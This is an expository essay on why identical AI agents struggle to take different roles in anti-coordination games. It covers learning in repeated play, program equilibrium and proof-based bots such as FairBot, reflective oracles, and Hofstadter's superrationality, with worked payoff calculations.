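In 1984, the economists Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently worked out what rationality alone implies about players' choices. Their procedure starts with all the actions in the game and deletes any that is not a best response to any belief about what the other player will do. It then deletes any action that is a best response only to beliefs in which the other player might choose a deleted action, and repeats this step until no more actions can be deleted. The remaining actions are called rationalizable. If the payoffs and the players' rationality are common knowledge, it follows only that each player will choose a rationalizable action.

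Sometimes this is enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Cooperating is never a best response, so only defecting survives. In the other games discussed so far, no choice is deleted. Holmes can justify going to Canterbury by expecting Moriarty at Dover. Moriarty would go to Dover if he expected Holmes there, Holmes would go there if he expected Moriarty at Canterbury, and so on. This endless chain, which Morgenstern regarded as a paradox, makes every choice in it rationalizable.

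Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger showed in 1995 that two players' conjectures (the probabilities each assigns to the other's actions) form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the other's payoffs and conjecture and knows that the other is rational. With three or more players, their result also requires that the players start from a common prior (the same initial probabilities) and that their conjectures be common knowledge.

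This gives another reading of mixed strategies, in which the probabilities describe what each player believes about the other, and neither has to randomize. But an equilibrium in beliefs may not coordinate the players' actions. In the anti-coordination game, two agents can each think that the other is equally likely to choose A or B, and each can know that the other thinks so. Both are then indifferent between A and B, and if they break the tie in the same way, they collide, even though they meet all of Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions.

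### Learning from repeated play

The assumption that a player knows another player's conjecture before the first move is strong. Perhaps players can start without this knowledge and learn to predict each other by playing the same game many times.

In a repeated game, a strategy is a complete rule that gives the probability of each action after every possible history of play. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who start with probabilities for their opponents' possible strategies, revise them on new evidence using Bayes' rule, and always choose a best response. In 1993 they proved that such players learn to predict one another and end up playing approximately as in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The proof requires their initial beliefs to contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives the opponents' actual strategies some positive probability, however small. A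 weaker condition is also enough, namely that no player gives zero probability to anything that has a positive probability of happening. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma example in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the players either cooperate forever or, after some finite time, both defect forever.

Two players can learn to predict each other even though each is trying to predict something that keeps changing. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) explains that an opponent's initial beliefs, its way of updating them and its way of choosing actions together form one fixed rule from histories to actions, and the player has to learn that rule.

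The grain of truth is much harder to get than it sounds. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) illustrates this with matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. Suppose each player believes that the other tosses a coin of unknown bias every round. After any history, one action will almost always look at least slightly better, so a rational player chooses it for certain. Neither player is then tossing a coin, so the strategies they actually use are not among those they considered.

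John Nachbar proved in 1997 that the problem is general. His theorem covers repeated games in which no action is always at least as good as the alternatives and in which a player can guarantee more by mixing than with any single action. Matching pennies qualifies, and so does the anti-coordination game, where a fixed action guarantees 0 and a fair coin guarantees 1/2. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, list four properties that no set of strategies can have together in such games:

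- The players learn to predict any opponent whose strategy is in the set.
- The set includes simple variations on its members, such as the same strategy with the actions renamed.
- For every randomizing strategy in the set, there is a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
- Each player always has an approximately best response in the set.

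Roughly, the conflict arises because any deterministic strategy for matching pennies that is supposed to learn and respond well has a simple variation that predicts its every move and beats it in every round. If the player learned to predict this opponent, it would stop losing, but by construction it never does. The theorem shows that a player open-minded enough to consider such variations can't count on its own best response being among the strategies its opponent considers. It doesn't show that every pair of players must fail.

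Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* concludes that, in some games, predictions are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time", whatever the players' beliefs or learning rules. The result assumes that, before play begins, chance adds a small random amount to each player's payoffs, which only that player sees. In matching pennies, if one player is certain to show heads and the other predicts this, the other's reply is certain too, and the first player should have shown tails. For both to predict well, at least one must randomize. A rational player randomizes only when two actions have exactly the same value, which has probability zero when payoffs are drawn from a continuous range. This argument covers players who care only about the current round, and Foster and Young extend the result to players who plan ahead.

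The average behaviour of copies may still look like an equilibrium even when they collide in every round. In fictitious play, a simple learning rule, each player expects the other to choose each action as often as it has in the past, and responds to that. Foster and Young note that in matching pennies the long-run frequencies approach those of the mixed equilibrium. Suppose two copies use fictitious play in the anti-coordination game and choose A when indifferent. Both choose A in the first round. Each has then seen A once and B never, so both choose B. The counts are now equal, so both choose A again, and the pattern repeats. Each plays A half the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, but they always choose the same action, so they receive 0 in every round instead of an average of 1/2.

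Wyeth and colleagues show that the grain-of-truth problem can be solved by giving up the third property on the list. They construct a set that contains every computable strategy and also the best responses to reasonable beliefs about the set. The construction relies on a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. The oracle can answer at random where a definite answer would contradict itself. Players using these strategies approach equilibrium even in matching pennies. The oracle can make two actions exactly equal in value, which Foster and Young's random payoffs prevent. A computer can approximate the strategies ever more closely, but it cannot calculate how close the approximation is at any stage.

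### Three recent results

Three recent papers on AI agents seem to disagree about whether similar agents reach equilibrium. They make different assumptions about what the agents can do and which games they play.

Li and Deng (2025) find in *Will AI Trade?* that equal computing power can be an obstacle. Each of their agents commits at the start to a sequence of actions that eventually repeats, and an agent's power is the length of the repeating part. In matching pennies, suppose the first agent wins when the actions match and repeats heads-tails, while the second repeats heads-tails-tails. The lengths 2 and 3 have no common factor, so over six rounds every action in one sequence meets every action in the other exactly once. The first agent therefore faces the same odds as it would against a coin that lands tails two times in three. It wins half the rounds and could win two-thirds by always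 playing tails, a gain of only 1/6. With longer sequences, the possible gain can shrink towards zero.

If the sequences are equally long, they line up, so for either agent some sequence of that length would win every round. One of the agents wins at most half the rounds, so it could always gain at least 1/2 by switching. Li and Deng prove that agents whose power grows without limit, and remains nearly equal, can approach an equilibrium in every two-player game if and only if their power is never exactly equal beyond some point. This result assumes that agents must use their full power. If they may also choose shorter sequences, one of them can always gain at least 1/3 in matching pennies, whether or not they are equally powerful.

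Li and Deng interpret the lack of equilibrium as continual adjustment, and so as a kind of trade, but their agents choose once and never react to anything. Their result is about whether an equilibrium exists for agents that can't randomize. The anti-coordination game has an equilibrium even when the agents have equal power, in which one agent repeats A forever and the other repeats B, but copies can't reach it.

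*The Symmetry Trap*, by Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, studies agents that learn by gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust an agent's parameters in the direction that raises its payoff. It proves that in symmetric anti-coordination games, agents with identical starting points stay identical and converge to the symmetric mixed equilibrium. In the two-agent game, suppose the agents choose A with probabilities x and y. The first agent's payoff is x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y, which changes at the rate 1 − 2y as x rises. Likewise, the second agent's payoff changes at the rate 1 − 2x as y rises. If both probabilities start at 0.9, both rates are −0.8, so both probabilities fall and settle at 1/2. If x starts at 0.51 and y at 0.49, the first rate is +0.02 and the second is −0.02, so the probabilities move apart and the agents end up at (A, B), where each gets 1.

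The mixed equilibrium is therefore a saddle point: agents that are exactly alike move toward it, and agents that differ move away. Emmons and colleagues found the same weakness in many games where the agents share a payoff. In these games, a mixed strategy can be locally optimal among strategies that all the agents share, and no agent can improve on it by deviating alone, but two agents can improve on it by deviating together in different directions. If two agents change their probabilities from 0.5 each to 0.6 and 0.4, the expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.52.

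In this small example any difference grows, though a tiny one takes a long time to become large. Karuturi and colleagues also derive a threshold below which differences between agents' architectures are too small to free them from the trap. They ran experiments with gradient learners, with language models playing repeated Hawk-Dove (another name for Chicken), and with simulated firms choosing how much to produce. They report sharp changes at the predicted thresholds and significant losses for identical agents.

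Kang has the most optimistic result. His agents update their beliefs about the opponent's strategy, draw one possible strategy at random from those beliefs, and choose a best response to it. The random draw is meant to resemble the way a language model produces output. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, an agent that responds to a single draw loses at most the probability that two separate draws would differ. For example, an agent that gives one strategy a 90% chance and another 10% loses at most 0.18. This loss disappears as the agents become surer, and play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game.

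Two of Kang's assumptions account for much of the difference from the other papers. He excludes a class of games that includes matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and, by his definition, the Holmes and Moriarty game, but not the anti-coordination game or Chicken. He also assumes a grain of truth. His agents choose from a finite menu of possible opponent strategies, which must include the true one, and observation must eventually rule out any alternative that would call for a different response. This is demanding when the opponent is also learning, because its true strategy is then its whole method of learning. Kang's simulations, in which copies of Qwen 3.5-27B played five repeated games, agree with the theory, but he designed the menus so that play would soon rule out the wrong strategies.

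| | Li and Deng | Karuturi and colleagues | Kang |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How agents choose** | Commit to a repeating sequence | Adjust probabilities to raise their payoff | Guess the opponent's strategy and respond |
| **Critical assumption** | No randomness | Identical starting points | A grain of truth |
| **Game** | Matching pennies | Anti-coordination | Matching pennies excluded |
| **Result** | No equilibrium with equal power | An equilibrium with poor payoffs | Eventually close to some equilibrium |

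The last two results are compatible because the trap is a Nash equilibrium. Kang's theorem implies that no agent could gain much by changing its strategy alone. Two agents that toss fair coins forever meet this condition, even though they collide half the time.

Simpler agents predict the opponent's single most likely next move and respond to it, as some prompts tell language models to do. Kang also proves that if these agents all learn to predict correctly, they eventually play an equilibrium of the one-round game. Two deterministic copies with the same information can't both learn to predict correctly in the anti-coordination game. Each responds with a different move from the one it predicts, and because both copies make the same move, both predictions are wrong.

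## Programs that read or run each other

An agent that has its opponent's source code can run it to learn how the opponent behaves, instead of playing many rounds. This works against an opponent that acts without predicting anything, such as one that always plays A. If the opponent also predicts by running the agent's code, each run starts another and the computation never ends, like the circular reasoning of Holmes and Moriarty.

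### Two programs that simulate each other

Suppose two agents play the anti-coordination game and both use this program:

1. Run the opponent's program against this one and note its action.
2. Play the other action.

If two agents' programs each begin by simulating the other, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on. Each simulation waits for the one inside it to finish, so none gets past this first step. The programs don't have to be identical for this to happen.

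A time limit would stop the simulations, but the rules then have to specify what a program plays when its time runs out. If they specify A for both agents, the agents collide. If they specify A for one and B for the other, the agents succeed, but only because the rules treat them differently.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) quotes an early statement of the problem by the economist Ken Binmore. In 1987 he imagined a game between Turing machines (idealised computers with unlimited memory) that exchange complete descriptions of themselves before playing. A universal Turing machine can run any other machine from its description, so a perfectly rational machine ought to be able to predict its opponent. But Binmore argued that it can't predict perfectly and also take part in the game, and he concluded that perfect rationality is in that sense an unattainable ideal.

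A program might avoid the endless loop by analysing its opponent's code instead of running it. Even so, no deterministic program can always halt and always play a best response in the anti-coordination game, whatever program it faces. Suppose R were such a program, and its opponent were a copycat that runs R against the copycat and plays whatever R plays. R always halts, so the copycat halts too, and both play the same action. But the best response in this game is the opposite action, so R has not played a best response.

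In 1990, the economist Luca Anderlini proved that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice. He extended the result to the case in which all the machines are economic optimizers. Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that when the players' algorithms are common knowledge, an algorithm can act rationally if it faces only a certain class of solvable games and opponents that also use rational algorithms. The outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. Rational play is also possible on many other collections of games and opponents, but no single algorithm is rational on all of them.

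The copycat argument does not cover programs that randomize. If R tosses a fair coin against the copycat, the copycat gets a separate toss when it runs R, and a fair coin is a best response to another fair coin. Several of the repairs below depend on this kind of randomness.

### Choosing a program instead of an action

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for games in which two players each submit a program, and the programs read each other's source code before choosing the players' actions. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, meaning that neither player could gain by submitting a different one. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that the concept requires the people who submit the programs to be rational, and leaves open how an agent should reason or learn for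 itself.

Their example is a pair of charitable funds run by AI systems whose code is public, perhaps because donors demand it. Each fund values a dollar spent on global warming at 2 units and a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both give a dollar to global warming, each gets 4 units, but if both clean their own streets, each gets only 3. Cleaning the streets is still better for each fund whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. The usual payoffs have the same structure:

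| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The simplest program that achieves cooperation compares source code. It cooperates if the opponent's program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

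Programmers have standard techniques for writing a program that contains its own full text for the comparison. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) mentions a BASIC program that J. V. Howard published in 1988. It prints "Same Program" when its input is an identical program and "Different Program" otherwise.

Tennenholtz proved that such programs can support a wide range of outcomes in any game. The theorem, as stated in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), is that a set of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium exactly when the players could produce it by acting independently and it gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could hold that player to.

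In the anti-coordination game, a payoff of 1 for each player meets this condition, but the programs that produce it differ, such as one that always plays A and one that always plays B. Two identical deterministic programs read the same source code, so they play the same action. Even a trivial difference in the text would be enough for them to play different actions, if both programs used it in the same way. For example, both could follow the rule that the program whose text comes first alphabetically plays A. This rule would work even if the only difference were a comment line added by one programmer, but it would fail if the files were exact copies.

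In the prisoner's dilemma, small differences in the text have the opposite effect. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld notes that one extra space, or "if different, defect" in place of "if equal, cooperate", is enough to make two programs meant to cooperate defect against each other. Filan took part in a tournament of such programs, in which many entrants searched the opponent's code for a string that was supposed to signal cooperation. Oesterheld recalls that the winner of an earlier tournament seems to have contained the expected words but defected anyway.

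### Simulation that stops at random

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that responds to the opponent's behaviour, so the spacing and wording of the opponent's code no longer matter. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at the opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.01. The first program cooperates immediately with probability 0.01. Otherwise it simulates the second, which cooperates immediately with probability 0.01 or else simulates the first, and so on. Each level that runs has a 0.01 chance of being the last, so the chain ends with probability 1. The innermost program cooperates and each program outside it copies its move, so both players always cooperate.

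The chain contains exactly k simulations with probability ε(1 − ε)^k, so the average number is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 99 when ε is 0.01 and 999 when ε is 0.001. Filan calls this wasteful, since two such programs spend a long time calling each other and the result is always the same. Oesterheld replies that a program could recognise the pattern in the code and work out the result without making the calls.

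The program is in equilibrium with itself because no other program gets a higher average payoff against it. Suppose the opponent submits some other program, which defects with probability d. The original program then defects with probability (1 − ε)d. In the payoff table, a player always gains 1 by defecting and loses 3 if the other player defects. The opponent's average payoff is therefore 3 + d − 3(1 − ε)d, or 3 − (2 − 3ε)d. This payoff is highest when d is 0, as long as ε is below 2/3. With ε = 0.01, an opponent that always defects gets 1.03 instead of 3.

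Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Immediate cooperation corresponds to the first round, and each simulation corresponds to one more round. Strategies for other repeated two-player games can become programs in the same way.

Cooper and colleagues point out that if three programs each simulate both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. For a small ε, that is nearly two, so the simulations can multiply forever. A program could simulate just one opponent, but if that opponent defects, the program may not be able to tell whether the opponent defected first or was punishing the third player.

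Cooper and colleagues give all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on copies of the sequence with one or more numbers removed from the front. The counts get smaller at each level of simulation, so the simulations end together. Cooper and colleagues prove that these programs can reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows, provided that each player gets strictly more than its guaranteed minimum. Without shared random numbers, no simulation-based programs can reach all of these outcomes. As in Tennenholtz's theorem, the players may submit different programs, so the result doesn't imply that identical programs can take different roles.

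### Proofs instead of simulations

A program can also try to prove what its opponent will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it and defects otherwise. The proofs start from the standard axioms of arithmetic, and statements about programs are written as statements about numbers.

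FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, as Vladimir Slepnev showed using a result in logic called Löb's theorem. This isn't obvious, because the search for a proof seems as circular as simulation. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other does, but the other's cooperation depends on finding a proof too, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent.

The theorem concerns statements for which the axioms can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true". It says that the axioms can then prove the statement itself. This is less trivial than it sounds, because no consistent system of this kind can prove in general that everything it proves is true. The argument for FairBot has four steps:

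1. Let S be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
2. If S has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, so S will be true. This follows from FairBot's definition, so the axioms can prove it.
3. By Löb's theorem, the axioms can therefore prove S.
4. FairBot finds that proof, and both programs cooperate.

Neither program has to run the other, and their code can differ. Barasz and colleagues show that two versions of FairBot cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they use different axioms. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as its axioms prove only true statements.

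The proof works the same way if cooperation is the worse outcome because, as Oesterheld explains in Filan's interview, "cooperate" and "defect" are just labels here. If a program plays A whenever it can prove that its opponent plays A, two copies will both play A, even if that is bad for them. Filan likens this to a self-fulfilling prophecy, which the programmer has to set up to produce the good outcome.

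FairBot as defined isn't quite a program, because it may have to search through infinitely many proofs, and no algorithm can always determine whether a proof exists. In 2019, Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It implies that two versions of FairBot that check every proof up to a fixed length, such as a million characters, will cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ. Cooper and colleagues note that in practice it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, whereas simulating the network only requires running it.

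### When different programs cooperate

Robust cooperation would be of limited use if both players had to pick the same method. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) checks every pairing of five programs. Oesterheld's simulation program, FairBot and two other proof-based programs all cooperate with one another under mild conditions. The fifth program, which compares source code, defects against these four, and they defect against it.

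One of the additional programs cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. This is easy to prove against a copy, because both halves of the implication are the same statement. It is almost as easy against the simulation program, which either cooperates immediately or does what its opponent does, and so cooperates if its opponent does. FairBot cooperates with the simulation program for the same reason, with the help of Löb's theorem.

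The other, PrudentBot, comes from Barasz and colleagues, who wanted a program that would exploit opponents that always cooperate. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and would defect against a program that always defects. Oesterheld's simulation program fails this test, since it cooperates with probability ε even with a program that always defects. He therefore requires only that the opponent defect against such a program with probability at least θ. PrudentBot and the simulation program then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, for example, they cooperate if θ is 0.99, but PrudentBot defects if θ is 0.995.

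Researchers disagree about whether a program should exploit constant cooperators. Barasz and colleagues argue that much of the world behaves like one. Their example is a cold virus that could mutate and put its host in hospital but almost certainly won't. Nobody thinks the host should infect friends in return. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld accepts that exploitation would often be sensible but describes a case where it backfires. A player might choose at random between a constant cooperator and a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the constant cooperator. A program that exploits the first then loses the cooperation of the second.

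### The anti-coordination game again

These programs succeed in the prisoner's dilemma because both players want both programs to take the same action, cooperation. Barasz and colleagues list other games as an open problem. They note that natural extensions of their programs turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining problem, but don't help solve it.

The anti-coordination game shows what can go wrong. The two calculations that follow are the author's own. Suppose each program plays A with probability ε and otherwise runs the opponent's program and does the opposite. As before, the simulations end with probability 1. Let x be the probability that a program plays A. It does so immediately with probability ε. With probability 1 − ε it simulates its opponent, and it then plays A if the simulated opponent plays B, which has probability 1 − x. So:

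x = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − x), which gives x = 1/(2 − ε).

The two agents run their programs separately, with their own random bits, so they choose different actions with probability 2x(1 − x), which equals 2(1 − ε)/(2 − ε)². This is about 0.4986 for ε = 0.1 and 0.49999 for ε = 0.01. It is always below 1/2, so the agents would do slightly better by tossing fair coins instead of running simulations.

The innermost program plays A, and each program outside it plays the opposite of the one it simulates, so an agent plays A if its chain contains an even number of simulations and B if the number is odd. The agents succeed when one plays A and the other plays B. They can fail because each simulation is a fresh run with new random bits, so the real opponent may act differently from the simulated one. This doesn't matter in the prisoner's dilemma, where every run ends in cooperation. If the two agents had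 the same random bits, their chains would be equally long, so they would always choose the same action and fail.

Programs that search for proofs about each other do even worse. Consider a program that plays B if it finds a proof of at most a million characters that its opponent plays A, and plays A otherwise. When it faces a copy of itself, any such proof would make both programs play B, so the proof's conclusion would be false. If the axioms prove only true statements, no such proof exists, so both programs play A and collide. The argument resembles Gödel's sentence that asserts its own unprovability, because the program plays A as a result of being unable to prove, within its limit, that its copy will. A proof longer than a million characters does exist, since anyone can run the program and write down every step.

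Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge instead look for combinations of actions that are consistent with what every program does in response to the others. Barasz and colleagues object that there may be several such combinations or none. If two programs each do the opposite of the other, there are two combinations, (A, B) and (B, A), and nothing in the programs favors either one.

### Reflective oracles

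In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. The best-known kind, a halting oracle, determines whether any ordinary program will eventually stop. Fallenstein and colleagues explain that a program with a halting oracle can predict opponents that lack one but can't in general predict an opponent that has one too, so halting oracles don't solve the problem of mutual prediction.

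A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does program M return 1 with probability greater than p?", where M may consult the same oracle. If the true probability is above p, the oracle must answer yes, and if it is below p, the oracle must answer no. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

Because the oracle can answer at random, a program can ask about its own behavior without causing a contradiction. For example, a program might ask whether it will return 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite of what the oracle answers. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always return 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always return 1, so either answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the one case where the oracle may randomize. No other probability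 of answering yes would avoid a contradiction.

Fallenstein and colleagues use this to build agents that choose well without simulating anyone. An agent asks the oracle which of its two actions has the higher expected payoff, then acts on the answer. It consults the oracle only once, so it always halts. If the two actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, and the agent then plays a mixed strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their questions reflectively, and that a reflective oracle always exists.

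Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, show that a computer can approximate at least one reflective oracle, though again there is no way to tell how close the approximation is. This implies that reflective oracles can't replace a halting oracle, because their random answers give too little information.

Leike and colleagues also consider agents that know neither their opponents' strategies nor the game. An agent that always takes the action it currently rates best may never learn enough, because it avoids any action that might do permanent damage. To make their agents explore, Leike and colleagues use Thompson sampling, in which an agent acts on one hypothesis drawn at random from its beliefs, as Kang's agents do. If all the agents use it and have access to the same reflective oracle, they approach a Nash equilibrium in any game that a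 computer can simulate.

The 2016 paper didn't fully prove its solution to the original grain-of-truth problem, in which the players know the game. Wyeth and colleagues supplied the proof in 2025. They also proved that every game a computer can simulate, including games with many moves, has a Nash equilibrium that the players can compute with a reflective oracle. Its strategies remain optimal even after moves that no player would make in that equilibrium.

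None of these results determines which equilibrium the agents reach. Fallenstein and colleagues show that for every Nash equilibrium of a game with finitely many players and actions, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it. Wyeth and colleagues write that the oracle "selects a commonly-known fixed point", so the agents coordinate by all consulting the same oracle.

In the anti-coordination game, each agent in effect queries the oracle about whether the other agent is more likely to play B than A, and plays A if the answer is yes. One reflective oracle answers yes to the first agent and no to the second, which leads to (A, B). Another gives the reverse answers, and a third answers both agents at random. The first two oracles can give the agents different answers only because one agent asks about agent 2 and the other asks about agent 1. Copies that don't know which agent they are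 both ask, "Is a copy of this program more likely to play B than A?", so the oracle has to answer yes with the same probability each time. If it always answered yes, both agents would play A, and if it always answered no, both would play B, so either answer would be wrong. It therefore has to answer yes or no at random with equal probability. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that separate calls to the oracle get independent answers, even when the question is the same, so the agents collide half the time.

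## Treating the other agent's choice as your own

Most of the agents considered so far predict what the other will do and then look for the best response. This is a strange method for copies, because whatever response one settles on, the other does too. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 magazine columns, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), that such agents should instead ask which choice would be best if they all made it. He called this superrationality.

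### Hofstadter's argument

Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect) without consulting anyone. Each friend played the same choice in nineteen prisoner's dilemmas, one against each of the others. In each game, two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors got $1 each. If only one player defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing.

His argument for cooperating has five steps:

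1. All the players face the same situation, and all of them decide by reasoning alone.
2. A valid argument is valid for everyone. If reasoning gives an answer, every player who reasons correctly reaches it, just as two schoolchildren in different states who correctly divide 507 by 13 both get 39.
3. So either everyone will cooperate or everyone will defect.
4. Each player gets $57 if everyone cooperates and $19 if everyone defects.
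5. So each player should cooperate.

Hofstadter added that each player must rely on the others to reason this way, rely on them to expect the same of everyone else, and so on. He thought this didn't require an endless chain of predictions, because a player only has to see that the situation is the same for everyone.

The second step is doubtful for people. For copies with the same information and no independent randomness, it is true by construction.

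### What his friends replied

Fourteen of the twenty defected and got $43 each. The six cooperators got $15 each.

The physicist Sidney Nagel lost a night's sleep over the letter. He wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it, because "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does". On that reasoning, he could treat the others' choices as already fixed, and D would earn him $5 instead of $3 against each cooperator and $1 instead of nothing against each defector.

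Hofstadter answered by imagining the other players' choices in sealed envelopes on the table. Suppose the envelopes hold answers to the division problem, and a player who was about to write 49 notices the mistake and writes 39. The sealed answers don't change, but the player now rightly expects them to be 39. In the same way, a player who finds a convincing argument for C should expect the envelopes to contain C.

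This shows that superrationality doesn't need telepathy, but it doesn't fully answer Nagel. He could accept the first four steps, agree that the envelopes will match his own choice, and still point out that D earns more than C whatever they contain. On this view, if defecting is rational, everyone will defect, and that is merely unfortunate. The disagreement is about the last step. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects, and one player's choice has no effect on the others. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out, and "I cooperate" is good news about what a copy will do. Both theories can accept that two copies will act alike, but they disagree about whether that is a reason to cooperate.

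Among the other friends, Martin Gardner, who wrote about mathematics, described an endless regress of anticipating the others' anticipations and defected with regret. Chris Morgan couldn't resolve the paradoxes, so he chose by coin toss and ended up cooperating. Dan Dennett cooperated because he would feel better about it, and Charles Brenner because he didn't want to be recorded in a magazine as a defector.

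Scott Buresh came closest to Hofstadter's method. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and predicted six or seven cooperators, which was an excellent forecast. He then calculated that defecting would earn him about three times as much as cooperating, so he defected. Hofstadter objected that Buresh had treated himself as typical when forecasting but not when calculating his payoff, since anyone else who calculated the same way would also defect.

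### Where it ends the deadlock

Two superrational copies don't need to predict anything in Chicken. They compare the strategies they could share. If both go straight with probability s, each expects:

3(1 − s)² + 1·(1 − s)s + 4·s(1 − s) + 0·s² = 3 − s − 2s²

This is highest when s is 0, so both drivers swerve and get 3 each, compared with 2 in the mixed equilibrium. Both swerving is not a Nash equilibrium, but exact copies can't change their actions one at a time. A superrational driver who wrongly takes a stranger for a copy may end up with 1.

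The best common strategy is sometimes mixed. If the payoff for going straight past a driver who swerves were 7 instead of 4, and each driver went straight with probability s, each driver's expected payoff would be 3 + 2s − 5s², which is highest at s = 0.2. Superrational drivers with separate random bits would then average 3.2 and crash in 4% of encounters.

Superrationality also settles Hi-Lo, since both choosing High is better than both choosing Low. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician, suggested a version for twenty people in separate cubicles. Anyone who pushes a button gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anybody does, those who held back get nothing. Hofstadter thought it was obvious that nobody should push, but Wolf said he would push without hesitation.

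Wolf's caution is more reasonable than it sounds. If each of the other nineteen independently holds back with probability q, holding back has an expected value of $1,000 × q¹⁹, which exceeds $100 only if q is above about 0.886. Hofstadter also described "reverberant doubt", in which a small doubt can grow. A player who wavers slightly realises that the others are probably wavering too, which is a better reason to waver, and clever players go through these steps faster. Copies that know they are copies avoid this problem, because each can be sure that the others will hold back if it does.

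### The Platonia dilemma

Hofstadter also described a case in which nobody wins if everyone makes the same choice. An imaginary trillionaire named Platonia writes to twenty leading rational thinkers, who don't know who the others are and can't share the prize. Each may send a telegram within 48 hours. If exactly one telegram arrives, its sender wins a billion dollars. Otherwise, nobody wins anything.

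All twenty players lose if they all reply or if none does, so Hofstadter proposed that each roll a die and reply only on a certain result. If everyone replies with probability p, the chance that exactly one does is 20p(1 − p)¹⁹. This is highest at p = 1/20, where it equals 0.95¹⁹, or about 37.7%. At that p, the chance that nobody replies is about 36%, and the chance that at least two do is about 26%. Each player's own chance of winning is just under 2%.

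Many people objected that a player whose roll means "don't reply" has no chance of winning and might as well reply anyway. Hofstadter answered that a player who would ignore the die never decided to obey it. For those who doubted their willpower, he imagined a button that rolls the die and, depending on the result, sends the telegram or doesn't, with no way to intervene.

Cheating is very tempting. If the other nineteen follow their dice, a player who always replies wins 37.7% of the time, so rolling the die is not a Nash equilibrium. (It would be one if all twenty valued the prize equally no matter who won it.) The superrational answer is again that if one player's reasons for ignoring a bad roll are good, so are everyone else's, and all twenty send telegrams. But the players have to apply this reasoning to the whole plan of rolling and following the die, because after the roll they no longer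 have the same information, and a player who considers only the choice at that point has a reason to cheat.

The anti-coordination game is the two-player version of the problem, without the conflict over who wins. The best strategy both players can share is to flip a fair coin, which succeeds half the time if their random bits are separate and never if they are shared. Superrational reasoning therefore leads copies to the best strategy they can share, but it can't assign them different roles.

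Hofstadter came close to this point in a story about two friends with the same taste in music. When two good concerts fall on the same evening, one friend plans to go to the concert she prefers and wishes the other would go to the second, because nobody else's report on it would be as reliable. But the more alike their tastes are, the more certain it is that both will go to the first. He used the story to show why it is futile to hope that a fellow reasoner will cooperate while defecting oneself, but it describes an anti-coordination problem equally well.

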